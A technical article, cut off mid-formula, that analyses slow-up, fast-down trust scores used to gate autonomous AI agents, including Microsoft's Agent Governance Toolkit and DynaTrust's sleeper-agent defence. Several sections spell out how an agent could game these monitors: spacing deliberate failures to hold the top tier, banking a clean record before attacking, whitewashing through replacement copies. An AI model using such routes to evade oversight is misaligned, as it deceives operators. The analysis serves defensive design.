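# Trust rules that rise slowly and fall fast for autonomous agents: stability, lockout, gaming and tuning

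## What a slow-up, fast-down trust rule is

Software agents now send payments, edit code and answer customers without a person approving each step, and their operators have to decide how much freedom to give each one. A common method is to keep a numerical trust score for each agent and update it after every success or failure the operator observes. Under a slow-up, fast-down rule, one failure lowers the score by more than one success raises it. The asymmetry ratio is the size of the drop divided by the size of the rise. Such rules are older than AI agents, and versions of them appear in internet protocols, online marketplaces and car insurance.

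Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. The agent's score runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 70. Each refund that survives an audit adds 1 point, and each refund that the auditor overturns takes off 9, so the asymmetry ratio is 9. The agent loses its permission to issue refunds if its score falls below 50, a threshold called the gate. Even an honest, competent agent gets some refunds wrong, because customers leave things out and order records contain mistakes. If it fails on 5 refunds in every 100, its base rate is 5%. Some recorded failures take 9 points off the score even though they carry no information about the agent, such as when the payment service goes down or the auditor misreads the policy. These failures and false reports are called noise.

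### Three families of rule

The shop's rule belongs to the simplest family, fixed steps. Write T for the score:

- after a success, T becomes T + u
- after a failure, T becomes T − d

Here u is 1 and d is 9, and the score stops at its floor and its ceiling.

The second family is AIMD, short for additive increase, multiplicative decrease. A success adds a constant a to the score T, and a failure multiplies T by a fraction b between 0 and 1. If b is one half, a failure takes 45 points from an agent at 90 but only 5 from an agent at 10, so the asymmetry ratio grows with the score. AIMD comes from internet congestion control, and there are convergence proofs for it in that setting.

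Rules in the third family count evidence. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed the score (g + 1) / (g + f + 2), where g is the amount of good evidence and f the amount of bad. An agent with no record starts at 0.5, and one with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8. Good and bad evidence count equally. To make the score fall fast, a designer multiplies each failure by a weight w, which gives (g + 1) / (g + wf + 2). With a weight of 9, the agent with one failure scores 0.44. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) applies such a weight to vehicles and roadside sensors that pool what they detect, and *DynaTrust* (2026) applies one to teams of language-model agents.

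With evidence counts, unlike the other two families, each new event moves the score less as the record grows. Jøsang and Ismail countered this by multiplying all old evidence by a forgetting factor, a number below 1, at each step. With a factor of 0.99 and unweighted outcomes, the record never holds more than 100 actions' worth of evidence, so the score soon reflects a change in the agent's conduct.

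In *Formal Analysis of Models for the Dynamics of Trust Based on Experiences* (1999), Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur classified such behaviour into six types, without tying it to any one formula. In "slow positive, fast negative" dynamics, an agent needs many good experiences to gain trust and only a few bad ones to lose it. "Slow negative, fast positive" is the reverse, and two balanced types, one slow and one fast, treat good and bad experiences alike. In the blindly positive type, enough good experiences make trust permanent, and in the blindly negative type, enough bad ones make distrust permanent. A rule designed to be slow positive, fast negative can become blindly negative once someone attaches a gate to it.

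### Why failures count for more

People's trust shows a similar asymmetry. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993, from research on nuclear energy, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events moved trust more than positive ones. The effect has limits. In the two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people's existing trust mattered as well as the kind of news. Language models behave somewhat similarly. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had models play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin. Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when the teammate was always right, but they were slow to cut it again after a failure,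 and two failures close together kept checking high far longer than two spread apart. Some designers copy the human pattern directly. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), for example, took a 3-to-1 ratio from behavioural research as the target for its trust model. That is sensible in a model of people, but it gives the shop no reason to use 3 to 1 on its refund agent.

Designers who explain the asymmetry give two reasons. The first is that a failure does more harm than a success does good. A hundred correct refunds save the shop some staff time, but a single refund to a fraud ring may wipe out that saving. Yu and Singh (2000) made a similar argument in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, saying that reputations should be hard to build up and easy to tear down, to protect whoever deals with an agent that cheats some of the time.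 They were responding to an earlier rule by Stephen Marsh, under which an agent's reputation could rise without interruption even if it cheated in a sizable share of its dealings.

The other reason is that the operator learns more about an agent from a failure than from a success. If good agents fail once in a hundred actions and bad agents once in ten, a failure is ten times as likely to come from a bad agent, whereas a success is almost as likely to come from either. Statisticians who monitor surgeons derive an exact ratio from this comparison. But the advantage depends on the setting. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned how far to rely on an AI that stated its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, their baseline trust moved more after its errors than after its correct answers, with learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. When it was underconfident, the order reversed,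 with rates of 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), a theoretical paper on advisers, accordingly assumes explicitly that failures become more informative, relative to successes, as an adviser's reputation rises.

Either of these reasons can easily apply without the other. A payment outage in the middle of a refund run can be expensive but provide no evidence about the agent. If an agent opens a customer's file unnecessarily, we may learn a good deal about it even if it does no damage.

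They also affect different parts of the system. If the score estimates how likely the agent is to fail, it should not include the cost of a failure. That cost belongs in the gate, which the shop can set higher for large refunds than for small ones. If a designer puts the cost into the step size, the score may still protect the shop, but it no longer estimates how likely the agent is to fail. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* justifies the extra weight on the grounds that trust should take a lot of consistent data to build and little inconsistent data to lose, and it acknowledges that the weighted update departs from the statistical rule it started from.

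### The break-even failure rate

Whatever the reason for the asymmetry, its effect on an agent depends on how often that agent fails. Take fixed steps, and let p be the share of actions on which the agent fails. On average, one action changes the score by

(1 − p)u − pd = u − p(u + d)

The average change is zero when p = u / (u + d), the break-even failure rate. It is positive below that rate and negative above it. If k is the asymmetry ratio, the break-even rate is 1 / (1 + k). With the shop's ratio of 9, break-even is one failure in ten. Several published rules for AI agents use a ratio of 5, which puts it at one in six.

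An agent that fails on 5% of its refunds gains half a point per refund on average, and one that fails on 15% loses half a point. Luck can hide this difference at first, but drift grows in proportion to the number of refunds, while the spread due to luck grows only with its square root. Over 400 refunds, ignoring the ceiling, the 5% agent would drift up by 200 points, with a standard deviation of about 44. So the better agent's score ends up near the top and the worse one's near the bottom, though both keep moving. By calculation, the 5% agent's score is exactly 100 about half the time and is recovering from recent failures the rest of the time.

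The other two families behave differently because the score's tendency to rise or fall depends on its current level. The table gives calculated long-run scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for an AIMD rule that adds 1 after each success and halves the score after each failure, and for evidence counts that weight each failure by 9.

| Rule | Agent fails on 5% | Agent fails on 10% | Agent fails on 15% |
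|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, +1 and −9 | near 100 | wanders over the whole range | near 0 |
| AIMD, +1 and halve | around 38 | around 18 | around 11 |
| Evidence counts, failures × 9 | 68 | 50 | 39 |

A fixed-step score is better at sorting agents into high and low groups than at measuring how often they fail. Agents that fail on 1% and 5% of their actions both finish near the top, while the scores of agents that fail on 9% and 11% slowly move apart, even though those agents are almost equally good. AIMD and evidence counts give each failure rate its own level, and the operator decides which levels are good enough by choosing the gate.

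With fixed steps, the danger is that the base rate of failure rises. Suppose the shop moves its agents to harder cases, on which even an honest, competent agent fails 12% of the time. That is above break-even, so every honest agent the shop employs will drift to the bottom, even though the ratio has not changed.

Conversely, a rule can look strict yet let scores rise easily because failures are rare. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave each failure 1.5 times the effect of a success. With a robot that was 90% reliable, total losses of trust were only 0.13 times total gains, close to the 0.17 that fixed steps would produce. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of failures. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at 50% reliability fixed steps would make losses 1.5 times gains, but the simulated ratio was 0.37, so something else in the model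 was also raising trust.

### How a gate makes a bad run permanent

All of this assumes that the agent keeps acting, but a gate can stop it. The refund agent starts at 70, and three failures among its first nine refunds take it below the gate at 50. An honest agent with a base failure rate of 5% has about a 4% chance of falling below the gate before its score rises well above it (computed, ignoring the ceiling). Agents that do rise well above the gate will still fall below it eventually. Because the score is capped at 100, even a long good record leaves them at most 50 points above the gate, and a cluster of failures will at some point use up that margin. An agent with the 5% rate that starts from 100 takes about 24,000 refunds on average to fall below the gate. A human clerk might never process that many, but a busy software agent could do so within weeks.

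An agent below the gate can get stuck there if the gate blocks the only activity that earns points, as it does in the shop. An agent at 49 issues no refunds, so the auditor has nothing to check and the score stays at 49. This is lockout, the state in which an agent is below the gate and cannot earn its way back. The agent may be as good as it ever was, but the shop no longer collects the evidence that would show it.

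Organisation theorists call this mechanism the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has once jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any process that repeats what has gone well is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. People who overrate an option discover their mistake because they keep trying it, while those who underrate it stay away and so don't get the evidence that would correct them.

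A gate that reduces sampling after poor results can bias estimates downward even when failures weigh no more than successes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which every observation counts equally. A learner draws two payoffs from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end with a negative average. A gate therefore adds a second asymmetry to any already present in the step sizes.

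In Denrell's example, the learner keeps drawing at least one more payoff, and a bias of this kind fades as observations accumulate. Likewise, a low-scoring agent that fails less often than the break-even rate can recover its score if the shop still gives it some small refunds to issue and counts them, but without any refunds the score stays low. *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (2014) describes the extreme case in a network where each agent scores its neighbours. A score could decay to zero and rule out all later cooperation, so the protocol keeps every score above a small positive floor.

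However, Denrell and March noted that protecting good options from hasty rejection, as second chances do, also makes people more likely to persist with bad ones. A locked-out agent may also be able to abandon its damaged identity and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, concludes that making losses larger than gains works only where identities cost something. Where identities are free, lockout does the most harm to honest agents that keep their names.

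An operator who wants to use a slow-up, fast-down rule therefore has four questions to answer:

1. Does the score settle, or does it keep swinging?
2. Do chance failures shut good agents out for good?
3. Can an agent profit by spacing out its failures? In the shop, one that never erred by accident could cheat on every eleventh refund and still come out a point ahead each round.
4. How large should the penalty be, given how often incidents happen?

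## Microsoft's agent toolkit and other published five-to-one rules

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as free software for controlling AI agents while they run. The toolkit checks each action against the operator's policies before the agent takes it, and can shut an agent down. It also keeps a trust score from 0 to 1000 for every agent. In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the engineer Imran Siddique wrote that sorting agents into trusted and untrusted "doesn't capture reality", and that a score that changes with behaviour works much better when the agents keep changing.

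The score puts each agent in one of five tiers. An agent below 300 is untrusted. It becomes probationary at 300, standard at 500, trusted at 700 and a verified partner at 900. New agents normally start at 500, the lowest score in the standard tier, so losing a single point demotes them.

Microsoft has published three different sets of rules for changing the trust score. The working Rust code in *agentmesh 3.1.0* uses fixed steps. *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit's editions in five programming languages, uses a moving average. In the *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which advises operators, scores recover with each day rather than with each action.

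| | Rust code | Specification | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent starts at | 500 | 500 | 600 with a verified human sponsor, 450 without a sponsor |
| Success | +10 | moves the score a tenth of the way to the maximum | after a violation, +10 per clean day |
| Failure | −50 | moves the score a tenth of the way to zero | takes 50 to 500 points off one of four component scores |
| No activity | × 0.95 per hour | −2 per hour, down to 100 | −2 per day after a week, with a floor for the higher tiers |

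Most of the specification's numbers are defaults that a programmer may change, but the tier boundaries are compulsory. Microsoft's tutorial for the Python edition, *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, nevertheless starts the standard tier at 400 and the probationary tier at 200. An agent with 450 points is therefore probationary in Rust and standard in Python.

The Rust defaults were the same in *agentmesh 3.2.2*. The documentation for version 4.0.0, *AgentMesh Rust crate*, describes the same scale, tiers and functions for recording successes and failures, but doesn't list the step sizes. The calculations below use the 3.1.0 defaults.

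### One failure in six

With 10 points for a success and 50 off for a failure, the asymmetry ratio is 5 and the break-even failure rate is one in six, or about 17%. That is lenient for the work Microsoft intended, such as booking flights, executing trades and managing infrastructure. An agent that got 10% of its trades wrong would still gain 4 points per trade on average, and its score would end up near 1000.

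An agent could also use up the whole allowance on purpose. Suppose it has 1000 points and fails every sixth action. Each failure takes it to 950 and the next five successes bring it back to 1000, so it never drops below 950 and stays a verified partner indefinitely. If it failed every fifth action instead, it would lose 10 points per round but still take more than 230 actions to fall below 500.

An agent loses 50 points whether it misspells a file name or deletes a customer database, so a malicious agent can make each failure do a lot of damage without a larger penalty. A long good record also lets an agent misbehave many times before its score falls far. If someone hijacks an agent that has 1000 points, it takes seven bad actions in a row to bring the score below 700, and eleven to bring it below 500.

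These results assume that the agent acts often. The Rust code lowers the score slightly for the time between recorded actions, but it also rounds the score to a whole number at each update. If an agent's score is near 1000 and its actions come less than about 35 seconds apart, the loss always rounds to zero. With a minute between actions, the agent loses about a point each time, and its score slowly falls under the one-in-six pattern.

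The specification includes a separate alarm for sudden changes in behaviour, which compares the types of action an agent took in the last hour with those it took over the last 30 days. That could catch the hijacked agent if the hijacker used it for unfamiliar work. It wouldn't catch the agent that fails every sixth action, because the alarm doesn't measure whether actions succeeded.

### A new agent on the edge

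The Rust code also sets the default gate at 500, which is a new agent's starting score. One success takes the agent to 510, and a failure after that takes it to 460. It needs five successes before it can fail once and still have 500 points. If it fails on 1% of actions, the chance of at least one failure in its first five actions is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

An agent can also fall below the gate later, through several failures close together. If the base rate p is below break-even, the total chance of falling below 500 before the score has risen well above it is 5p / (1 − p). This formula ignores the ceiling and idle time and assumes that failures are independent. The table compares a start at 500 with a start at 600, the score that the calibration guide gives an agent with a verified sponsor.

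| Base rate | Falls below 500 after starting at 500 | Falls below 500 after starting at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 56% | 10% |

With the same ratio and gate, raising the starting score by 100 points cuts the share of honest agents demoted early from about one in four to fewer than one in a hundred, at a 5% base rate.

The program around the trust score determines what happens to a demoted agent. The Rust code only checks whether the agent is at or above the gate, and it keeps adding 10 points for every reported success, however low the score is. If the operator blocks risky actions but lets the agent read files, and records those reads as successes, an agent that failed on its first action needs five reads to get from 450 back to 500. If the operator blocks everything, the agent can't earn points and stays locked out.

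A blocked agent at 450 also keeps losing 5% of its score per hour, so within eight hours it falls into the untrusted tier without having done anything. A person can raise its score by hand, using a function in the code. The agent's owner could also register it again under a new name to get a starting score of 500, a tactic known as whitewashing. The specification makes this harder by tying every agent to a human sponsor and by letting an agent cap the scores of helper agents it creates.

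Some trust thresholds are higher than a new agent's starting score. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a companion specification for agents that work with each other, sets the default threshold for trusting another agent at 700. In its worked example, an agent with 500 points proves its identity correctly but is still rejected. With the Rust step sizes, that agent needs 20 successes in a row to qualify, or about 29 actions on average if it fails 5% of the time. The operator has to give it other work so it can earn those points.

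### What an idle weekend costs

An hourly decay factor of 0.95 compounds quickly. A perfect score of 1000 falls to 488 after 14 idle hours, so an agent that works office hours can finish the day as a verified partner and be below the gate the next morning. Over a 62-hour weekend the score falls to 42, and the agent then needs 46 successes in a row to get back to 500.

Under the specification's default, the agent loses 124 points over the same weekend, which leaves it at 876. Under the calibration guide it loses none, because decay begins only after seven days without activity. The guide also prevents decay from taking a verified partner below 700 or a trusted agent below 500. Microsoft says this keeps scheduled downtime from locking agents out.

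In the Rust code, slow work causes the same problem as idleness. An agent that completes one task an hour and never fails gains 10 points per task and loses 5% of its score between tasks. Its score settles at about 200 points, in the untrusted tier. To stay at or above 500, a new agent that never fails has to complete a task about every 24 minutes, day and night.

Some decay is sensible, because old evidence is less informative about an agent whose software may have changed. But stale evidence should make the operator less certain about an agent, and the Rust code instead makes the operator distrust it. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a score whose evidence fades moves back towards 0.5, where an agent with no record starts. The Rust score decays towards 0, so after 14 hours an agent with a perfect record ranks below one with no record. Route flap damping, discussed later, does the opposite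 and lets penalties fade over time.

### Moving averages are asymmetric too

The specification uses a moving average with a weight of 0.1, which appears to treat successes and failures alike. If T is a score on the scale from 0 to 1000, then:

- after a success, T becomes 0.9T + 100
- after a failure, T becomes 0.9T

A success therefore adds a tenth of the distance to 1000, and a failure removes a tenth of the score. At 500 both steps are 50 points. At 900 a success adds 10 and a failure removes 90, so the asymmetry ratio is 9. For a score T the ratio is T / (1000 − T), which grows without limit as T approaches 1000 and is below 1 when T is under 500.

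On average, the score settles at 1000 times the agent's success rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time hovers around 950, with a standard deviation of about 50 points, and one that fails one time in six hovers around 833. So there is no single break-even rate, and the operator can read an agent's recent success rate from its score. The agent that deliberately fails every sixth action would swing between 787 and 874, so it would keep the trusted tier but could never hold the top one.

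Moving averages also recover faster from bursts of noise. Suppose a payment service goes down and an agent with a perfect score fails 20 times in a row. With fixed steps, its score falls from 1000 to 0, and it needs 50 successes to get back to 500. With the moving average, its score falls to about 122, and it needs six. The drawback is that old failures soon count for little, so an agent that really did go wrong also needs only six successes to get back to 500.

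However, the Rust package also contains a second scoring system that uses the moving average, and there a burst of failures can do permanent damage. Microsoft's *reward_support.rs* marks an agent as revoked when its score falls below 200, and nothing in that file removes the mark. If all the evidence concerns one kind of behaviour, nine failures in a row are enough to revoke a new agent, and 16 are enough to revoke one with a perfect score. The agent stays revoked even if its score climbs back to 1000, which makes the rule blindly negative in Jonker and Treur's terms.

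The Python edition handles bursts of failures separately. Its behaviour monitor quarantines an agent after 20 consecutive failures and by default releases it after 15 minutes, which suits short outages. But the tutorial's sample code records a policy violation each time the program reports a call from a quarantined agent, so an agent that keeps retrying a broken service during quarantine would lose trust on every try.

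### Five scores in one

The specification uses five moving averages, which the calculations so far have treated as one number. They track security and policy compliance (weighted 25% each), output quality (20%), and resource use and cooperation with other agents (15% each).

The toolkit's Rust code counts a failure five times as heavily as a success, but this reverses the asymmetry in the Python edition, at least at first. Completing a task raises an agent's scores for both policy compliance and output quality, while failing lowers only the score for output quality. Microsoft's reason is that an agent can fail at a task while following every policy, which is true. But if all five parts of the trust score start halfway and the total is their weighted sum, a new agent would gain 22.5 points from a first success and lose only 10 from a first failure, a ratio of more than two to one in favour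 of success.

The effect is larger in the long run. Suppose an agent fails half of its tasks and produces no other evidence. Its policy compliance score rises to the maximum, because successes raise it and task failures never lower it. Its output quality score settles around the middle, and the other three parts stay where they started. Its total rises from 500 to about 625. Even an agent that fails every task falls no lower than 400, and the Python edition revokes agents only below 300, so task failures alone can't get an agent revoked.

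Policy violations and security events lower their component scores, but good conduct elsewhere can keep the total high. The tutorial gives the example of an agent that tries to reach an unauthorised outside address. If the agent had a perfect record, the attempt would lower its security score from 100 to 90 and its total from 1000 to 975. The agent would lose the top tier only after five such attempts in a row. Even with a security score of zero, an agent with full marks for everything else would have 750 points and still be trusted.

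A weighted total like this one can't act as a security gate, so an operator who uses it needs a separate one. Microsoft's toolkit has other defences, including policy checks before each action, so a low-ranking security score doesn't leave the operator unprotected.

### When one agent's failure costs another

The specification also lowers the scores of agents that have worked with an offender. Each incident has a severity between 0 and 1, and the offender loses 100 points times the severity. An agent that has worked directly with the offender loses

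severity × w × 0.3 × 100 × 0.5

where w measures how often the two have interacted and reaches its maximum of 1 after 100 interactions. For agents two steps away, the last factor is 0.25. In the tutorial's example, an agent makes an unauthorised call with a severity of 0.5. It loses 50 points and its partner loses 7.5. That figure implies a partnership of at least 100 interactions, although the sample code records only two.

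Spreading a penalty to nearby agents makes sense if the problem spreads too. A hijacked agent may have passed bad instructions or corrupted files to the agents around it, so an operator has good reason to look at them more closely. But if an agent did nothing wrong and received nothing harmful, the operator is deliberately adding noise to its trust score.

A positive signal adds 5 points only to the agent that earned it, so well-connected agents lose points for their partners' violations without gaining any from their partners' successes. Suppose a coordinating agent has 20 close partners, each as busy as it is, and all 21 agents commit a violation of severity 0.5 on 1% of their actions. Per action, the coordinator gains an average of 4.95 points from its own successes, loses 0.5 to its own violations and loses 1.5 to its partners'. With 60 such partners, its score would drift downwards even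 though it is as reliable as everyone else. These figures leave out agents two steps away, which would add to the losses.

The Rust version is harsher on close partners. It doesn't halve the penalty, so the partner in the tutorial's example would lose 15 points. It also stores interactions from A to B separately from those from B to A, and subtracts the penalty once for each direction. If both directions have reached 100 interactions, the partner loses 30 points for an incident in which the offender lost 50. The Rust version does stop spreading the penalty after one step.

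An operator who wants to protect a valuable agent's score now has a reason to keep that agent away from newcomers and agents with mixed records, which then get less work and fewer chances to earn points.

### Recovery by the calendar

Microsoft's calibration guide limits how fast a score can rise. After a policy violation, the score recovers by 10 points per day of clean conduct. No agent may gain more than 50 points in a day, and every agent must spend seven days under observation before it moves up a tier.

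These limits prevent the rapid promotion that the Rust code allows. In that code, a new agent can reach the trusted tier with 20 quick successes at any harmless task, which might take a minute. Under the guide, earning the same 200 points takes at least four days, and promotion takes at least seven.

A rule that counts failures by the action and recovery by the day is much harder on busy agents, even if they are as careful on each action as less busy ones. A violation takes 50 points off the compliance score, which makes up 35% of the total, so the total falls by 17.5. The total recovers by 10 points a day, so regaining the loss takes 1.75 clean days. An agent that performs 10 actions a day can therefore keep its score steady with about one violation in 18 actions, but an agent that performs 1,000 a day can commit only one in 1,750.

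The guide sets a separate minimum score for each kind of action, so an agent with a moderate score is not locked out completely. In the profile for ordinary companies, an agent needs 200 points to read data, 500 to write it, 600 to send email, 700 to deploy software and 900 for administration. This follows the principle that an action should require a higher score if its failure would do more harm. An agent that falls just below 600 can no longer send email but can still write data, and its record there shows whether it has improved.

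The scoring rules can reward an agent for falling below 300. Such an agent loses all its permissions until someone has investigated and registered it again, but it then receives the starting score for its type, which is 600 if it has a verified sponsor. An agent that stops at 310 gains at most 10 points a day, so it needs 29 days to reach 600. If the investigation takes less time than that, the agent that behaved worse reaches 600 first. A quarantined agent, by contrast, returns with a score of 300.

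### The same ratio elsewhere

Two other systems for governing AI agents, Nomotic and the ACGP protocol, add 0.01 after a success and subtract 0.05 after a failure. On a 0-to-1 scale, these are the same steps as in Microsoft's Rust code, so the break-even failure rate is also one in six, whatever tasks the agents perform.

If designers had each derived the five-to-one ratio from data on how often agents fail, their agreement would be good evidence for it. The comments in Microsoft's code list the default reward and penalty but give no reason for making the penalty five times the reward. The section on surgeons takes up whether the ratio fits any real failure rate, and shows how statisticians calculate the penalty from the failure rates they want to tell apart.

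The ratio also doesn't determine how large the steps should be. A rule that adds 1 point and subtracts 5 on Microsoft's scale would have the same break-even rate as the current one, but it would take 101 failures in a row, instead of 11, to bring an agent from 1000 to below 500. An honest agent that started at 600 would have ten times as many steps between itself and the gate. Small steps therefore protect good agents from bad luck, but they also give bad agents more time.

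*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working proposal for an internet standard), leaves the scoring formula open. As with credit bureaus, the standard would cover identities, evidence collection and the format for exchanging scores, but several organisations could score the same agent from the same kinds of evidence, each with its own method. Whoever relies on a score would choose which organisation to believe. Leaving the formula open lets scorers compete and correct each other's mistakes. But if a scorer keeps its formula secret, an operator can't calculate the break-even rate, and neither can an honest agent's owner who wants to know why its score is falling.

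### Letting people decide on promotion

Other designs use different procedures for raising and lowering trust. In the Progressive Trust Internet-Draft and the Digital Apprentice paper, people approve an agent's promotion, but demotion can be automatic. Microsoft's calibration guide has a milder version. Software limits an agent to read-only access as soon as its score falls below 500, and a person must review the case within 24 hours. After a quarantine, only a person can reinstate the agent. Microsoft's commercial products have moved in a similar direction. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* that new features would assess each agent's risk and could block it from making changes, require a person to step in or shut it down.

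The case for this division is that a wrongful demotion interrupts some work and can be undone by a reviewer, while a wrongful promotion gives a bad agent access to something valuable. A reviewer can also use information that isn't in the score, such as a log showing that a payment outage caused all the failures.

Reviewers' time is limited, however, and the scoring rule determines how much of it the operator needs. If an operator started 1,000 honest agents with a base rate of 5% on the Rust defaults, about 260 would fall below the gate early on, and each would need a review. Starting them at 600 instead would reduce that to about seven reviews.

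Human review also keeps fast agents demoted for more of the time, because they lose their tier sooner but wait just as long for a person to restore it. Leaving idle decay aside, an agent with a 5% base rate that starts from 1000 falls below 900 after about 650 actions on average. Suppose it then takes a day for someone to restore its top tier and full score. At 50 actions a day, the agent falls after about 13 days and spends 7% of its time demoted. At 1,000 actions a day, an equally reliable agent falls after about 16 hours and spends 60% of its time demoted. A company with fast agents would have to lower the gate, speed up the reviews or let software handle routine promotions.

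Requiring a person to approve promotions also doesn't stop an agent that spaces out its failures afterwards. With the Rust defaults, the agent that fails every sixth action never drops below 950, so once a person has approved it for the top tier, its score never triggers another review.

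## Weighted evidence scores in teams of language-model agents

Scores based on evidence counts estimate how often an agent succeeds, unlike Microsoft's fixed steps. A penalty weight, w, makes each failure count w times. An agent with 20 successes and no failures scores 0.95. With w = 3, its first failure lowers the score to 0.84 and its second to 0.75.

Without the weight, the score is the operator's best estimate of the agent's probability of success, if every value seemed equally likely at the start. The estimate comes from the beta distribution, which gave Jøsang and Ismail's system its name. ElSalamouny (2009) pointed out that this estimate assumes the probability never changes, but a language-model agent can change overnight if someone updates the model or plants new instructions in its memory. A forgetting factor helps with this, and designers of peer-to-peer networks used one long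 before language models.

Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gives beta scores to language-model agents that negotiate with each other. The language model only counts what happened, and ordinary code calculates the score, which stays between 1/12 and 11/12. A gate set at 0.95 would therefore shut out every agent, even one that had never failed.

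### How DynaTrust isolates an agent

*DynaTrust* (March 2026) defends teams of agents against sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent passes to another. It lets clearly harmless instructions through and sends the rest to a jury of trusted agents whose roles fit the task. A juror's vote counts for more if it has a high trust score and reports high confidence. The verdict determines whether the instruction goes ahead, and it also changes the sender's trust score.

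Write g for good evidence and b for bad evidence, with the penalty already included in b. The score is g / (g + b), and:

- after a safe instruction, g becomes g + c
- after an unsafe instruction, b becomes b + cw

Here c is larger for critical tasks, such as writing code. A larger c makes the score both rise and fall faster, so it doesn't change the asymmetry.

When an agent's score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust disconnects it from the team and starts a copy in its place. The copy keeps the agent's role and abilities but not its memory, and it begins with full trust. The team keeps working without anyone having to step in.

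The paper describes w only as much greater than 1, but one of its examples gives a rough lower bound. Over 100 turns that included 20 attacks, DynaTrust isolated a compromised coding agent at turn 69, when the agent's score was 0.226. At least one attack came later, so at most 19 of the first 69 turns were attacks. If the system recorded every attack as a failure and every other turn as a success, w must have been about 9 or more.

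With w at 9, an agent that attacked on every tenth turn would settle at a score of 0.5, and DynaTrust would never isolate it. The updates also never discount old evidence, so a long clean record would protect an agent that later attacked. After 100 clean actions, an agent would need 26 recorded attacks in a row to fall below 0.3, and after 1,000 it would need 260. The jury could still block each attack, but the score becomes less effective against sleeper agents the longer they wait to attack.

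### When one task in six is an attack

The experiment mixed programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard coding test, with harmful requests from the AdvBench collection in a 5 to 1 ratio. It covered four software frameworks for agent teams and five language models. Some coding agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then passed on harmful instructions or code.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Honest tasks completed | Honest tasks wrongly flagged |
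|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent at its first failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The share of attacks blocked excludes the roughly 7% that the language models refused by themselves. DynaTrust was only slightly less secure than the zero-tolerance rule, and the team completed far more of its work. This is good evidence for tolerating an occasional failure by an agent.

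An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked only 48.7% of the attacks. But most of DynaTrust's lead came from its screening and jury. With those on and the trust updates off, DynaTrust still blocked about 80% on average (computed from the results for each framework and model). The trust updates added about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms from 6.6% to a little over 2%.

AgentShield may also have done worse because it wasn't designed for this kind of test. It concentrates its checks on the best-connected agents and judges each message without considering the sender's history. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the same system under a new name. In that paper's tests, it recovered 92.5% of the accuracy that teams answering quiz and reasoning questions had lost to attacks.

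In the experiment, one task in six was an attack, a higher rate than most operators will face. At that rate, DynaTrust would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks in 600 tasks and raise 11 false alarms, so nearly 90% of its alarms would be real. If only one task in 1,000 were an attack and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, 100,000 tasks would produce the same 92 catches but about 2,200 false alarms, so only 4% of the alarms would be real.

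The trust score would also lose most of its usefulness. With w at 9, an honest agent that the auditors wrongly flag on 2.2% of its actions settles at 0.83, far enough above 0.3 that false alarms wouldn't get it isolated. But a sleeper agent that attacks once in 1,000 actions also settles at 0.83, because its attacks add little to the false alarms it already collects. To find such an agent, the operator needs a more accurate auditor, because a larger penalty weight would increase the penalty for false alarms as well as for attacks.

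### When the fault is in the model

Replacing an agent with a copy fixes a fault in its memory, such as planted instructions, but not a fault in the language model, which the copy shares. Researchers have trained models to respond to hidden triggers, and such triggers can survive later safety training. If an agent were built on such a model, the operator would in effect whitewash it for the attacker each time it was caught, by replacing it with a copy that started with full trust and the same trigger.

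DynaTrust's experiment couldn't test this because a separate model wrote the attacks. The models behind the coding agents had no fault, so a copy was bound to be clean. A shared fault could also affect the jury. The paper acknowledges that colluding agents could get past the checks by supporting each other, and jurors built on one faulty model might support each other without colluding.

An operator can limit this by tracking which agents share a model. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does so for teams of agents that debate a question and then combine their answers. It caps the total influence of agents built on the same model, so that ten copies don't count as ten independent sources. Under attack, the system got 62% of hard mathematics problems right, compared with 54% for a plain beta score, the best of the alternatives. It also checks each new answer before using it, so the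 cap may not explain the gain.

The same idea would work for replacement agents. If the operator kept a score for each model as well as each agent, a new copy could start from its model's score. After several copies of one model had failed, the next copy would start with little trust.

### Where a weighted score settles

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use the same kind of score with a forgetting factor, λ:

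- after a success, g becomes λg + 1 and b becomes λb
- after a failure, g becomes λg and b becomes λb + w

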